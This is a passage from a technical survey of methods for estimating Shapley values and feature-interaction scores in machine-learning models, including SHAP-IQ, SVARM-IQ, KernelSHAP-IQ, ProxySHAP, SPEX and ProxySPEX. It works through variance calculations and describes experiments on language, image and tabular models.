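ShapleyOG's extra computation is worthwhile when the model is slow to evaluate. At 0.01 seconds per evaluation, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner, but from 0.1 seconds upwards, ShapleyOG had the lower error for the same total time. Large language models and games that require retraining take well over 0.1 seconds per evaluation, while a small tabular model usually runs far too quickly for the extra computation to help.

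### Explaining many inputs with a learned model

These estimators start from scratch for every input. If we need scores for thousands of predictions from the same model, we can train a second neural network to output them. FastSHAP, which Jethani and others published in 2022, trains this network on KernelSHAP's regression loss across many inputs, so training doesn't require exact scores. Each explanation then takes a single pass through the network. Musco and Witter regard this as a different problem from their own, because it shares information between inputs. However, the error for a particular input depends on how well the network generalises, and more computation on that input can't reduce it. For an important prediction, or one whose input is unlike the training data, it is safer to run a sampling estimator as well.

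## Estimating interaction scores from a sample of subsets

Interactions are harder to estimate than single-feature scores. A marginal contribution is the difference between two values of v, but a discrete derivative of order s combines 2ˢ values with alternating signs, so a pair requires four values and a triple requires eight. Independent errors in these values accumulate even when the values are subtracted, and the interaction is often small compared with the values.

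Suppose each of the eight values in the running example has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Feature 1's Shapley value of 6 then has a standard error of 0.37, or 6% of the score. The Shapley interaction index (SII) of features 1 and 2 is 7.5 with a standard error of 0.71, or 9%. The three-way score of 3 has a standard error of 1.41, or 47%. These standard errors assume that every coalition is evaluated, and sampling coalitions would add further error.

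There are also many more scores to estimate, since the number of sets of size k grows like nᵏ. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

### Random orders

SII treats a set as a single player in a random order, so permutation sampling uses only the orders in which the set's members arrive consecutively. In the running example, features 1 and 2 are adjacent in four of the six orders, and the other two orders provide no information about this pair. Their derivative is 6 in the two orders where feature 3 comes last and 9 in the two where it comes first, so the average is 7.5.

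With 100 features, an order has 99 neighbouring pairs, so it updates only 2% of the pair scores. The standard algorithm, as Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, describe it, spends four evaluations on each of these pairs. At that rate, it takes 19,800 evaluations to get an average of one derivative per pair, and almost 1.3 million to get one per triple. (Neighbouring pairs share some coalitions, so storing their values would roughly halve the cost for pairs.)

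For the Shapley–Taylor index, every ordering of the features gives a derivative for every set of the maximum size, because the members of a set don't have to be adjacent in the ordering. But for pairs among 100 features, a single ordering requires 19,800 evaluations.

If we need the score of only one pair, we can draw the set of features already present directly instead of generating random orders. Each draw requires evaluating four coalitions, however many features there are. The derivative of features 1 and 2 has a variance of 2.25, so four draws, or 16 evaluations, reduce the standard error to a tenth of the score.

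### SHAP-IQ: one evaluation for every score

SHAP-IQ extends sample reuse from single features to interactions. If we write out all the derivatives in an index, each coalition T appears exactly once in the score of every set S. It counts positively if an even number of S's members are missing from T and negatively if an odd number are missing. The estimate is

$$\hat I_S=\frac1m\sum_{T\ \text{sampled}}\frac{v(T)}{q(T)}\,(-1)^{|S\setminus T|}\,p_{|T\setminus S|}$$

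where m is the number of samples, q(T) is the probability of drawing T, and p is the weight that the index gives to a derivative at a coalition of that size.

In the running example, the coalition {1,3} has a value of 2, and every pair derivative has a weight of 1/2 under SII. The coalition therefore contributes +1 to the score of {1,3}. It contributes −1 to each of the scores of {1,2} and {2,3}, because each of those pairs has only one member in the coalition.

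The estimates are unbiased, and their sample variances give rough error bars. Users can estimate SII, the Banzhaf index, Shapley–Taylor and the highest order of Faith-Shap from the same evaluations, and can compute only the scores they need. If the budget allows, SHAP-IQ evaluates all the very small and very large coalitions and samples only those in between.

The weakness is the same as for single features, namely that the variance depends on the size of v. It gets worse with each order. The table shows the running example when we draw a coalition size at random and then a coalition of that size:

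| Score | Exact value | Variance per evaluation | Evaluations for a standard error of 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 6 | 46 | 130 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 7.5 | 281 | 500 |
| All three features | 3 | 1,339 | 15,000 |

For one chosen pair, direct sampling needed 16 evaluations instead of 500. SHAP-IQ makes sense when we want many scores from the same evaluations.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on a language model that classifies film reviews and on an image classifier, with 14 players in each game. It estimated SII more accurately than permutation sampling did. However, their plots of k-SII scores up to order 4 were more accurate when they left out the sampled coalitions and kept only the small and large ones that SHAP-IQ had evaluated in full, because sampling noise introduced more error than omitting the middle sizes did.

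### SVARM-IQ: averaging similar coalitions

Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, reduce this noise by extending Stratified SVARM from single features to interactions. For each pair i and j, they sort coalitions by which members of the pair are present and by the number of other features. Each group is a stratum, and the method keeps a separate average of v for it. The SII estimate is then

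$$\hat I_{ij}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{n-2}\Big[\bar v_\ell^{\,ij}-\bar v_\ell^{\,i}-\bar v_\ell^{\,j}+\bar v_\ell^{\,\emptyset}\Big]$$

where the superscript lists the members of the pair that are present and ℓ is the number of other features.

For each pair, every coalition belongs to exactly one stratum, so one evaluation still updates all the scores. The coalition {1,5,9}, for example, counts as "only feature 1, plus two others" for the pair {1,2}, and as "both, plus one other" for the pair {5,9}. The method can estimate several indices and interaction orders from one sample, so users can choose the index after sampling.

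One test used a single image that a vision transformer had classified correctly, with 16 image patches as the players. With 5,000 of the 65,536 coalitions, SVARM-IQ's scores for patches and pairs looked almost identical to the exact ones, while those from permutation sampling were visibly wrong. This was a single run, but in repeated runs on this model and on a language model, SVARM-IQ also had lower average errors than SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling for pairs and triples.

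The problem is the number of strata, which is 14,440 for the pairs among 20 features, about two million for the pairs among 100, and 127 million for the triples among 100. With a normal budget, many strata in the larger games get few samples or none. The proof of the error bound avoids this by assuming a warm-up that evaluates a coalition for each stratum not already covered in full. For the pairs among 100 features, the warm-up alone would take about 1.9 million evaluations. The practical algorithm skips the warm-up, so the error bound doesn't cover the budgets people would use for large games.

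### KernelSHAP-IQ: regression, one order at a time

In tests on neural networks, regression estimated Faith-Shap better than SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ did, but SHAP-IQ was better on synthetic games with 30 features. Until 2024, it was unclear whether a suitable regression existed for SII.

KernelSHAP-IQ, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, first estimates the Shapley values with KernelSHAP. It then calculates how far the additive prediction is from v on each sampled coalition, and fits pair scores to these residuals. With φ for the Shapley values and I for the pair scores, the order-2 prediction is

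$$\hat v_2(T)=\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i-\frac12\sum_{|\{i,j\}\cap T|=1}I_{ij}$$

The second sum covers the pairs with one member in T and one outside. In the running example, the Shapley values predict 6 for the coalition {1}, although its value is 2. Feature 1 is in this coalition and features 2 and 3 are outside it, so we subtract half of 7.5 + 1.5. The new prediction is 1.5, the same as the k-SII sum for {1} in the section on interaction scores.

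For triples, the method fits another regression to what remains after fitting the pairs. It also has to use the SII weights directly for the smallest and largest coalitions, because the regression doesn't weight them correctly at this order. Errors carry over from each order to the next, so poor Shapley values lead to poor pair scores and even worse triple scores.

A simpler version fits all orders in a single regression with KernelSHAP's weights. It doesn't converge to the exact interaction scores, even when it uses every coalition, but it can be more accurate with few coalitions. On the film-review model, the step-by-step version soon became more accurate as the number of coalitions grew, and it beat SVARM-IQ for triples. Both versions clearly beat the sampling methods on bike-rental and house-price models with 12 and 8 features.

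However, a regression needs more evaluations than unknowns, which soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With 100 features, the matrix for the triples would have 26 billion entries and take up about 200 gigabytes.

### ProxySHAP: exact scores for an approximate model

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoids having one unknown per interaction. It draws coalitions, with every size equally likely, and evaluates v on them. It then trains boosted trees to predict v and computes the trees' exact interaction scores with the leaf formulas described earlier. It can also correct these scores by adding estimates of the interaction scores of the trees' remaining error, computed from the same coalitions with SHAP-IQ's formula.

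Witter and colleagues correct single-feature scores in the same way. This works for interactions too, because their scores are also linear in v. Let f be the tree model and r = v − f its error. A discrete derivative is a sum of values with fixed signs, so for every coalition T, the derivative of v equals the derivative of f plus the derivative of r. An interaction score averages derivatives with fixed weights, which preserves the sum:

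$$I_S(v)=I_S(f)+I_S(v-f)$$

Suppose again that the trees have learned everything in the running example except the 3 added when all three features are present. They give the pair {1,2} a score of 6 and the other pairs 0. Their error is 3 for the full set and 0 for every other subset. Correcting for it adds 1.5 to each pair's score, which gives the correct scores of 7.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The variance per evaluation falls from 281 to 6.75 for {1,2} and from 1,339 to 27 for the triple.

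Without the correction, the scores keep the trees' bias but are quick to compute, since only sets whose features share a path in some tree need a score. The correction gives nearly every set a non-zero score, so the method then has to compute a score for every set.

### When the correction makes things worse

For single features, the correction usually helps. For interactions, its noise can exceed the bias it removes. Thies and colleagues prove that, for SII scores of order k ≥ 2,

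$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat I_S(r)\big)\le C_k\,\frac{R^2\,n^{k-1}}{m}$$

where R is the largest absolute error of the trees on any coalition, m is the budget and C depends only on k. Their proof contains the exact factor that multiplies R²/m, so we can calculate the worst case. The last column of the table assumes that the trees are never wrong by more than 0.1:

| Features | Order | n^(k−1) | Exact factor | Budget for a standard error of 0.01 |
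| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 58 | 5,800 |
| 20 | 3 | 400 | 395 | 39,500 |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 223 | 22,300 |
| 100 | 3 | 10,000 | 5,770 | 577,000 |

Real proxies should do better than the worst case, which requires an error of 0.1 on every coalition. However, the variance can actually grow with n as the bound does. For example, if the error is the same constant for all coalitions, its interactions are all zero, but the estimated corrections still have exactly the variance in the bound.

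The bound also assumes that the trees are fixed before sampling, but ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions to train them and to estimate the correction. Setting aside separate coalitions for the correction made the results worse, but it also left fewer coalitions for each step. This comparison doesn't test the ten-part cross-fitting that improved Witter and colleagues' single-feature estimates.

Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for games with fewer than 30 features. For larger games, they recommend it only if the budget is much larger than n^(k−1), which in their experiments on medium-sized games meant more than 10,000 evaluations. They based these recommendations on a comparison of the error with and without the correction on 32 tabular datasets. The correction reduced the error for pairs with up to 90 features if the budget was large enough. For triples, it increased the error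 above 30 features, even at large budgets.

The bound alone can't show whether the correction will help, because it covers only the noise, and the result also depends on the bias of the trees. For pairs, the exact factor is lower for Banzhaf interactions (42 for 20 features and 91 for 100) than for SII. Yet with 35,000 evaluations, the correction stopped helping Banzhaf estimates at about 35 features, far fewer than for SII.

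### Results on 54 datasets

The main experiments covered tabular, image, language and graph models with 12 to 1,776 players. For each dataset, Thies and colleagues explained 30 predictions and measured the relative squared error, the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact scores. The main competitors were KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX, which also fits trees but keeps only their largest Fourier terms.

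ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. The exceptions depend on the order and the number of features:

| | Pairs (SII) | Triples (SII) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 30 features | ProxySHAP usually best, and the correction helps | ProxySHAP best, and the correction helps mainly in the smaller games |
| About 30 to 40 features | KernelSHAP-IQ best on some datasets at large budgets | ProxySHAP best, usually without the correction |
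| More features | ProxySHAP best, with the correction only at large budgets | ProxySHAP best without the correction |

The datasets on which KernelSHAP-IQ won included those on soybean diseases, radar signals and student dropout, which have 33 to 36 features. So regression can still be the better choice when there are enough evaluations to fit every pair.

Thies and colleagues also tried replacing the trees with a linear regression that has a term for each interaction. This version was sometimes more accurate than the trees, for example on triples in a cancer dataset with 30 features. Like KernelSHAP-IQ, it becomes impractical in large games because each interaction adds another unknown.

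The tree settings also affect accuracy. Shallow trees worked best at small budgets and deeper ones at large budgets. For datasets with more than 1,000 features, 2,000 trees of depth three were much more accurate than XGBoost's default of 100 trees of depth six, at every budget tested. A full search for good settings improved the scores further but took a lot of computing time. Replacing SHAP-IQ with SVARM-IQ or KernelSHAP-IQ in the correction step made no consistent difference in the five games used for that comparison.

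ProxySHAP ran faster than ProxySPEX when evaluating the model took almost no time. When each evaluation took 100 milliseconds, evaluations accounted for most of the running time and the difference largely disappeared.

### Explaining how CLIP matches images and captions

CLIP scores how well a caption matches an image. The players are image patches and words or word fragments, about 60 to 72 in total, and the interesting interaction scores are for pairs of a patch and a word. Thies and colleagues explained the scores that two versions of CLIP gave 200 image–caption pairs, using an order-2 index that resembles Faith-Shap but weights all coalitions equally.

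With this many players, they couldn't compute exact scores, so they ranked the players by estimated score and measured how quickly CLIP's output rose as they added the top-ranked players and fell as they removed them. At budgets from 1,000 to 100,000 model calls, ProxySHAP without the correction gave a better trade-off between this measure and computing time than ProxySPEX or the linear regression that earlier researchers used. Adding the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the result.

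ProxySHAP's advantage was smaller against a stronger version of the regression method. CLIP processes the image and the caption separately before comparing them, so this version masks each separately and then combines every masked image with every masked caption. For the version of CLIP with smaller patches, 1,000 model calls gave about 26,000 values of v. Against this stronger method, ProxySHAP was useful mainly when few model calls were allowed.

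### Do the tests favour trees?

In 24 of the 54 datasets, the model being explained is itself a boosted tree ensemble. Under marginal removal, its value function is a sum of leaf games, a form that ProxySHAP's trees can represent. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour their method, but say it keeps its advantage on other kinds of model, including image and language transformers, graph networks, CLIP, and TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. They also cite synthetic games as evidence.

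This is a good answer for small games, but the 30 datasets with other kinds of model have at most 35 players. The evidence for larger games without tree models comes from CLIP, where the exact scores are unknown, and from synthetic games with 70 and 90 players. Each synthetic game is a sum of at most 30 terms, and each term applies only when every member of some set is present. A tree with a single long branch can represent such a term exactly, so these games also suit tree proxies. ProxySHAP is a sensible first choice for a neural network with 100 features, but nobody has measured its error against exact scores there.

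## Finding the interactions that matter among hundreds of features

A film review of 500 words contains 124,750 pairs of words, 20.7 million triples and 255 billion sets of five. The regressions in the previous section need one unknown for every set they score, so at this length even listing the candidates is infeasible. A method for long inputs has to find the important sets without checking every candidate.

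That can work only if few sets are important. Identifying one of the 255 billion possible sets of five among 500 features takes about 38 bits, so identifying a hundred takes about 3,800 bits. A few thousand evaluations of v could plausibly supply that much. If each of the 2⁵⁰⁰ coalitions could have an unrelated value, no realistic number of evaluations would help.

### The assumption: few interactions, and small ones

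*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a small number of interactions account for most of the variation in v (sparsity) and that each of these interactions involves only a few features (low degree).

The most direct evidence comes from inputs short enough for researchers to evaluate every coalition. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares language models' outputs on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input with a reconstruction from the largest interactions alone. The top 3% gave a close match. With ten players, 3% is about 30 interactions, but with 100 players it would be about 4 × 10²⁸. A manageable number of interactions can therefore be enough for a long text only if the important share shrinks enormously as texts grow, and results on short texts can't show that it does.

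The choice of description also affects how sparse a model looks. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) allows both AND interactions, which need all their members present, and OR interactions, which need at least one. Its procedure searches for the sparsest combination of the two, so some of the sparsity comes from the search.

The evidence is less direct for long texts. In film reviews of 256 to 511 words, Kang and colleagues' method found about 100 interactions on average, counting single-word effects, and these explained 76% of the variation in a classifier's output. But the method is built to return a short list, so it would return one even if the model were not sparse, and the remaining 24% could consist of thousands of small interactions.

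Some simple models break the assumption. For example, a classifier might count the positive and negative words in a review and output whichever kind is more common. Each word's effect then depends on how close the count is, so every word interacts slightly with every other, and no short list of interactions describes the model. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail on such a model.

### The Fourier form of a game

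SPEX looks for Fourier coefficients, which OddSHAP also used for single-feature scores. They describe v as a sum of parity terms:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$$

The sign is positive when the coalition contains an even number of T's members. If we drop feature 3 from the running example, four values remain:

| Set | v | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
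| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| {1} | 2 | 2 | −2.5 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| {1,2} | 8 | 6 | 1.5 |

The coefficient of the empty set is the average of the four values. For the coalition {1}, the terms for {1} and {1,2} change sign, which gives a value of 2.5 + 2.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 2. Feature 1's coefficient is −2.5, so its term rises from −2.5 to +2.5 when the feature is added, and the feature raises the output by 5 on average.

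We can compute the other scores from the Fourier coefficients with simple formulas. The Banzhaf interaction of T is (−2)^|T| F(T), which is 4 × 1.5 = 6 for the pair. Kang and colleagues also give conversions to Möbius coefficients, SII, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap.

Parities are used because noise affects their coefficients less. A pair's Möbius coefficient depends on only four coalitions, however many features there are, and each of those coalitions contains at most two features. If each value has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the coefficient has an error of 2σ. For a set of five, which combines 32 values, the error is 5.7σ. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all the evaluated coalitions, so with 10,000 random ones the measurement errors contribute only σ/100. Multiplying by four to get the pair's Banzhaf interaction gives 0.04σ, one-fiftieth of the Möbius coefficient's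 error. Kang and others published a search for sparse Möbius coefficients in 2024, but report that it failed in practice because of amplified noise.

But parities describe large AND interactions badly. If an output of 1 requires d features together, the single Möbius coefficient becomes 2ᵈ Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/2ᵈ. Three features give eight coefficients of 1/8, while ten give 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. Random masks that keep half the features would include all ten only about once in 1,024 draws, so regression on the same masks would also have difficulty detecting this interaction.

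### SPEX: adding coefficients together in bins

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, first gives each feature a random label of b bits. A set's label has a 1 in each position where an odd number of its members' labels have a 1. Only 2ᵇ labels are possible, so many sets share each one.

The labels also determine which coalitions to evaluate. For each of the 2ᵇ possible selections of bit positions, SPEX evaluates the coalition of features whose labels have an odd number of ones in the selected positions. A Fourier transform of the resulting 2ᵇ values gives, for each label, the sum of the coefficients of all the sets with that label. Each label therefore acts as a bin, and if v is sparse, most bins contain at most one large coefficient.

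Suppose the three features of the running example have the labels 01, 10 and 11. The pair {1,2} then has the label 11, the same as feature 3. The four coalitions to evaluate, ∅, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2}, have the values 0, 2, 0 and 8, so the reading for bin 11 is (0 − 2 − 0 + 8)/4 = 1.5. This is the sum of the pair's coefficient in the full game, 1.875, and feature 3's coefficient, −0.375.

### Shifted masks show which set is in a bin

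One measurement alone doesn't identify the set, so SPEX repeats it with some features flipped in every mask, from present to absent or from absent to present. This changes the sign of a set's coefficient if an odd number of its members were flipped, and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

| Feature flipped | Coalitions evaluated | Values | Reading for bin 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | ∅, {1,3}, {2,3}, {1,2} | 0, 2, 0, 8 | 1.5 |
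| 1 | {1}, {3}, {1,2,3}, {2} | 2, 0, 11, 0 | −2.25 |
| 2 | {2}, {1,2,3}, {3}, {1} | 0, 11, 0, 2 | −2.25 |
| 3 | {3}, {1}, {2}, {1,2,3} | 0, 2, 0, 11 | 2.25 |

The sign changes when we flip feature 1 or feature 2 but not when we flip feature 3, so the large coefficient in the bin must belong to {1,2}. Undoing the sign changes and averaging the four readings gives 2.06, close to the true 1.875. The method saves no evaluations in this small example, because the four rows together cover all eight coalitions.

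SPEX needs about 50 shifts for a 500-word review, whereas flipping one feature at a time would take 500. It needs fewer because each shift flips many features, which are determined by an error-correcting code called a BCH code. BCH codes, once standard in digital communications, add check bits to a message so that a receiver can correct up to t wrong bits.

Here the message is a row of n bits with a 1 for each member of the unknown set, and the signs of the readings supply the check bits. SPEX cannot read the message directly, so it sets every message bit to 0. If the set has three members, three of those bits are wrong. The decoder corrects them, and their positions identify the members of the set.

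Smaller coefficients in the same bin can make some of the signs wrong. Kang and colleagues show that decoding succeeds if the number of set members plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With their setting of t = 5, the decoder can identify a set of three despite two wrong signs, but it can identify a set of five only if every sign is right. Soft decoding refines this method by treating readings near zero as uncertain and trying several versions of them. It can succeed with more wrong signs, but this isn't guaranteed. Finally, SPEX checks that the decoded set has the bin's label.

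### Message passing and the number of model calls

With 256 bins and 100 large coefficients, about a third of the coefficients share a bin with another large one. SPEX therefore uses three independent labellings, and only about 3% of the coefficients would share a bin in all three.

Message passing resolves many of the remaining collisions. When SPEX identifies a set in one bin, it subtracts that set's estimated contribution from the matching bins in all three labellings. This can leave a single large coefficient in a bin that previously had two, and SPEX then tries to decode that bin again. In the example, subtracting the pair's 1.875 from the reading of 1.5 would leave −0.375, which is feature 3's coefficient. The process stops when no bin yields a new set.

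For C labellings of b bits each, the number of model calls is about

$$C\cdot 2^b\cdot t\log_2 n$$

Kang and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. For inputs of 467 to 973 features, the code requires 50 shifts. Including the unshifted masks, the total is 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 calls. Doubling the input length adds only about five shifts, or 3,840 calls. With b = 6 the total is 9,792, and with b = 4 it is 2,448, but fewer bins mean more collisions.

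SPEX chooses all the masks in advance, so users can run the calls in parallel, but it can't use early results to choose later masks. Kang and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of its accuracy to future work. The lemma on decoding covers one bin at a time and doesn't bound the error of the final explanation. For inputs with few enough features to list all the small sets, Kang and colleagues suggest skipping the bins and fitting the Fourier coefficients directly with a LASSO, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero.

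### Results on reviews and long documents

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, a DistilBERT model classified film reviews. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting information in a passage. The players were words in the film reviews and DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA. For the two question-answering tasks, v measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer.

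The table gives the R² on 10,000 new random masks, the share of the variation in v that each explanation predicts. The single-feature column uses the better of LIME, which fits a sparse linear model, and a regression based on Banzhaf values. The last column uses the best interaction method that could run at that length:

| Task and length | SPEX | Single features | Other interaction methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
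| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | — |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | — |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | — |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | — |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | — |

SPEX beats the single-feature methods at every input length, but the margin varies widely. On medium-length HotpotQA inputs, a third-order regression that lists every candidate interaction does better than SPEX. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX leaves half the variation unexplained, so the sparsity assumption fits that task less well than it fits film reviews.

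SHAP scores had an R² of −17 on the longest reviews, which is worse than always predicting the average. This is a poor reason to reject them, because Shapley scores divide the full output among the words and aren't meant to predict the output when half the words are missing.

HotpotQA also comes with human labels for the sentences that support each answer. Kang and colleagues measured what share of the members of each method's ten strongest interactions were labelled sentences. SPEX had a higher share than third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf at every budget. For one input of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. Agreement with human labels doesn't by itself show that the model used those sentences, but with 341,376 possible triples, SPEX would be unlikely to find the labelled one by chance.

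An interaction can be hard to understand even after it has been found. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reviews the HotpotQA application and concludes that complex Boolean interactions between words or phrases are still hard for researchers to interpret.

### ProxySPEX: large interactions contain smaller ones

Tens of thousands of calls per explanation is too many for a large language model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number in *ProxySPEX* by further assuming that important interactions are hierarchical. If three words interact strongly, some of the pairs and single words within that group should also have large coefficients.

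To test this, they took the sets of features with the k largest Fourier coefficients and removed one member at a time from each set. They computed the share of each set's smaller sets that were also in the top k, then averaged these shares over the k sets. If the top four sets are ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the first three score 1. The pair scores 1/2, because {1} is in the list and {3} isn't, so the average is 7/8. On 20 inputs from each of two tasks, film reviews and image captions, the average was above 80% for every k they tried.

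A high rate is partly expected. A single feature passes automatically if the empty set, whose coefficient is the average output, is in the list. An AND of three features also passes, because its eight Fourier coefficients all have the same size. Still, the result suggests that pure parities, in which a combination matters but none of its parts do, are rare in these models. Butler and colleagues also counted the sets for which every subset was in the top k. This stricter rate fell somewhat as k grew but still supported the hierarchy.

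Gradient-boosted trees suit hierarchical interactions, in which some feature also has an effect alone, because they choose one split at a time. A tree can split on that feature first and then find a partner that changes its effect. With a pure parity of five features, no split reduces the error until the tree has split on four of them. Boosted trees did poorly in simulations with ten such parities, but they clearly beat neural networks, random forests and the LASSO on hierarchical functions.

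ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2, then trains boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks. It computes the trees' Fourier coefficients from the leaves upwards. Where a tree splits on feature i, the coefficient of each set T is the average of its coefficients in the "absent" and "present" branches. The coefficient of T with i added is half the difference, absent minus present.

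The two-feature game above fits in one tree, which splits first on feature 1. The "present" branch then splits on feature 2, with leaves of 2 and 8, so its coefficients are 5 for ∅ and −3 for {2}. The "absent" branch is always 0. Combining the branches gives 2.5 for ∅, −2.5 for {1}, −1.5 for {2} and 1.5 for {1,2}, as in the table.

Finally, ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on reviews and captions. An optional regression on the original outputs re-estimates the remaining coefficients if cross-validation shows an improvement. Dropping the smaller coefficients makes the explanation shorter but less accurate, which is one reason ProxySHAP skips this step.

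### Ten times fewer calls

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and image–caption pairs with 60 to 85 patches and words. The models were DistilBERT for reviews, CLIP-ViT-B/32 for captions and Llama 3 models for questions. (The main text names versions with 8 billion parameters, while the appendix names the 3-billion version that Kang and colleagues used.)

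The budget was a multiple of n log₂ n, which for 100 sentences meant between 1,300 and 5,300 calls. ProxySPEX's explanations were on average 15% to 25% more faithful than those of the LASSO with one coefficient per feature. ProxySPEX kept improving as the budget grew, but the LASSO soon stopped. On reviews and captions, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. Its total running time was only about three times shorter for DistilBERT and five times shorter for CLIP, because fitting the trees takes time.

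None of these models is current. DistilBERT dates from 2019, CLIP from 2021, and the Llama 3 models from 2024. GPT-4o mini, which Kang and colleagues used in the next example, is also from 2024. The methods can run on newer models because they need only inputs and output scores, but the findings about sparsity and hierarchy may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

### A trolley that is heading away from people

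Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a harmless version of the trolley problem. The runaway trolley is heading away from five people, and pulling the lever might strain the user's muscles. Asked whether "you should not pull the lever" is true, the model wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time.

SHAP attributed more of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley" than to any other words. SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". These words are typical of the original problem, so the model may have been answering that problem from memory.

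*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" barely affected the answers, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the error rate to almost zero. This test is better evidence than the scores because it changes the prompt and checks the prediction. Showing that the effect needs all four words would also require replacing "pulling" and "lever" alone.

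Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did almost as badly, with 11.8% correct answers, but apparently for a different reason. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, about physical strain. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it supports the correct answer.

### Training images and attention heads

The players can be training examples instead of parts of the input. Butler and colleagues explained an image classifier's predictions by treating each of the 50,000 training images in the CIFAR-10 dataset as a player. The value of a coalition was the margin by which a ResNet trained on only those images favoured the correct class. Each evaluation therefore required training a network, but another team had already trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data.

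For 60 test images, ProxySPEX looked for training images worth more together than separately (synergies) and for images that duplicated each other. The images it identified as duplicates look alike. The synergies are harder to judge, and Butler and colleagues say their definition doesn't isolate synergy perfectly. In one case it selected redundant bird images. A stronger test would remove the selected images, retrain the network and check whether the prediction changes as expected.

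In their other case study, the players were attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the value was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They studied three layers at a time (96 heads) and evaluated 5,000 random subsets in about two and a half hours on one GPU. They used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the pruned models were more accurate than models pruned with the LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random choices. With so few questions, the standard error of each accuracy is four to five percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

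Heads in the early layers contributed almost independently, while interactions mattered more in the later layers, mostly between heads in the same layer. Part of this interaction may come from the experiment itself, because after removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the output of the remaining heads in that layer, which made each head's effect depend on how many others were present. The scaling can't easily explain the difference between layers, though, since they also used it in the early layers and found little interaction there.

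By contrast, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ignores interactions between attention heads. It switches off random subsets of heads and fits a LASSO with one coefficient per head. In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this took up to 50 times fewer evaluations than testing heads one by one. Removing as few as five of the heads it found reduced performance on a skill such as mathematics by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks.

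This is consistent with the interactions in the later layers. Finding a few heads that are necessary for a skill is easier than predicting accuracy for every subset of heads, and large individual effects can be detectable even if a linear model fits poorly overall. Bair and colleagues also found that keeping only the selected heads gave poor results, so a list of necessary heads leaves out much of the computation.

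### Choosing terms for a simpler model

Most applications of these methods explain an existing model, but they can also help build a simpler one. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses SPEX to find interactions in a large pretrained model for tabular data, then adds the strongest ones to an additive model, which people can read term by term.

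On regression tasks with one added interaction, its average rank by prediction error (lower is better) was 1.82, compared with 3.56 for FAST and 6.71 for RuleFit, two other ways of selecting interactions. With seven interactions, its rank was 4.03, compared with 5.06 for FAST and 4.71 for RuleFit, so most of the advantage came from the first few. The choice of score mattered more as the number of interactions grew. All the scores tested did about equally well with one interaction, but with six, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap had average ranks of about 3.5, compared with 5.4 for SII and 6.1 for the Banzhaf index.

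### From paragraphs to sentences to words

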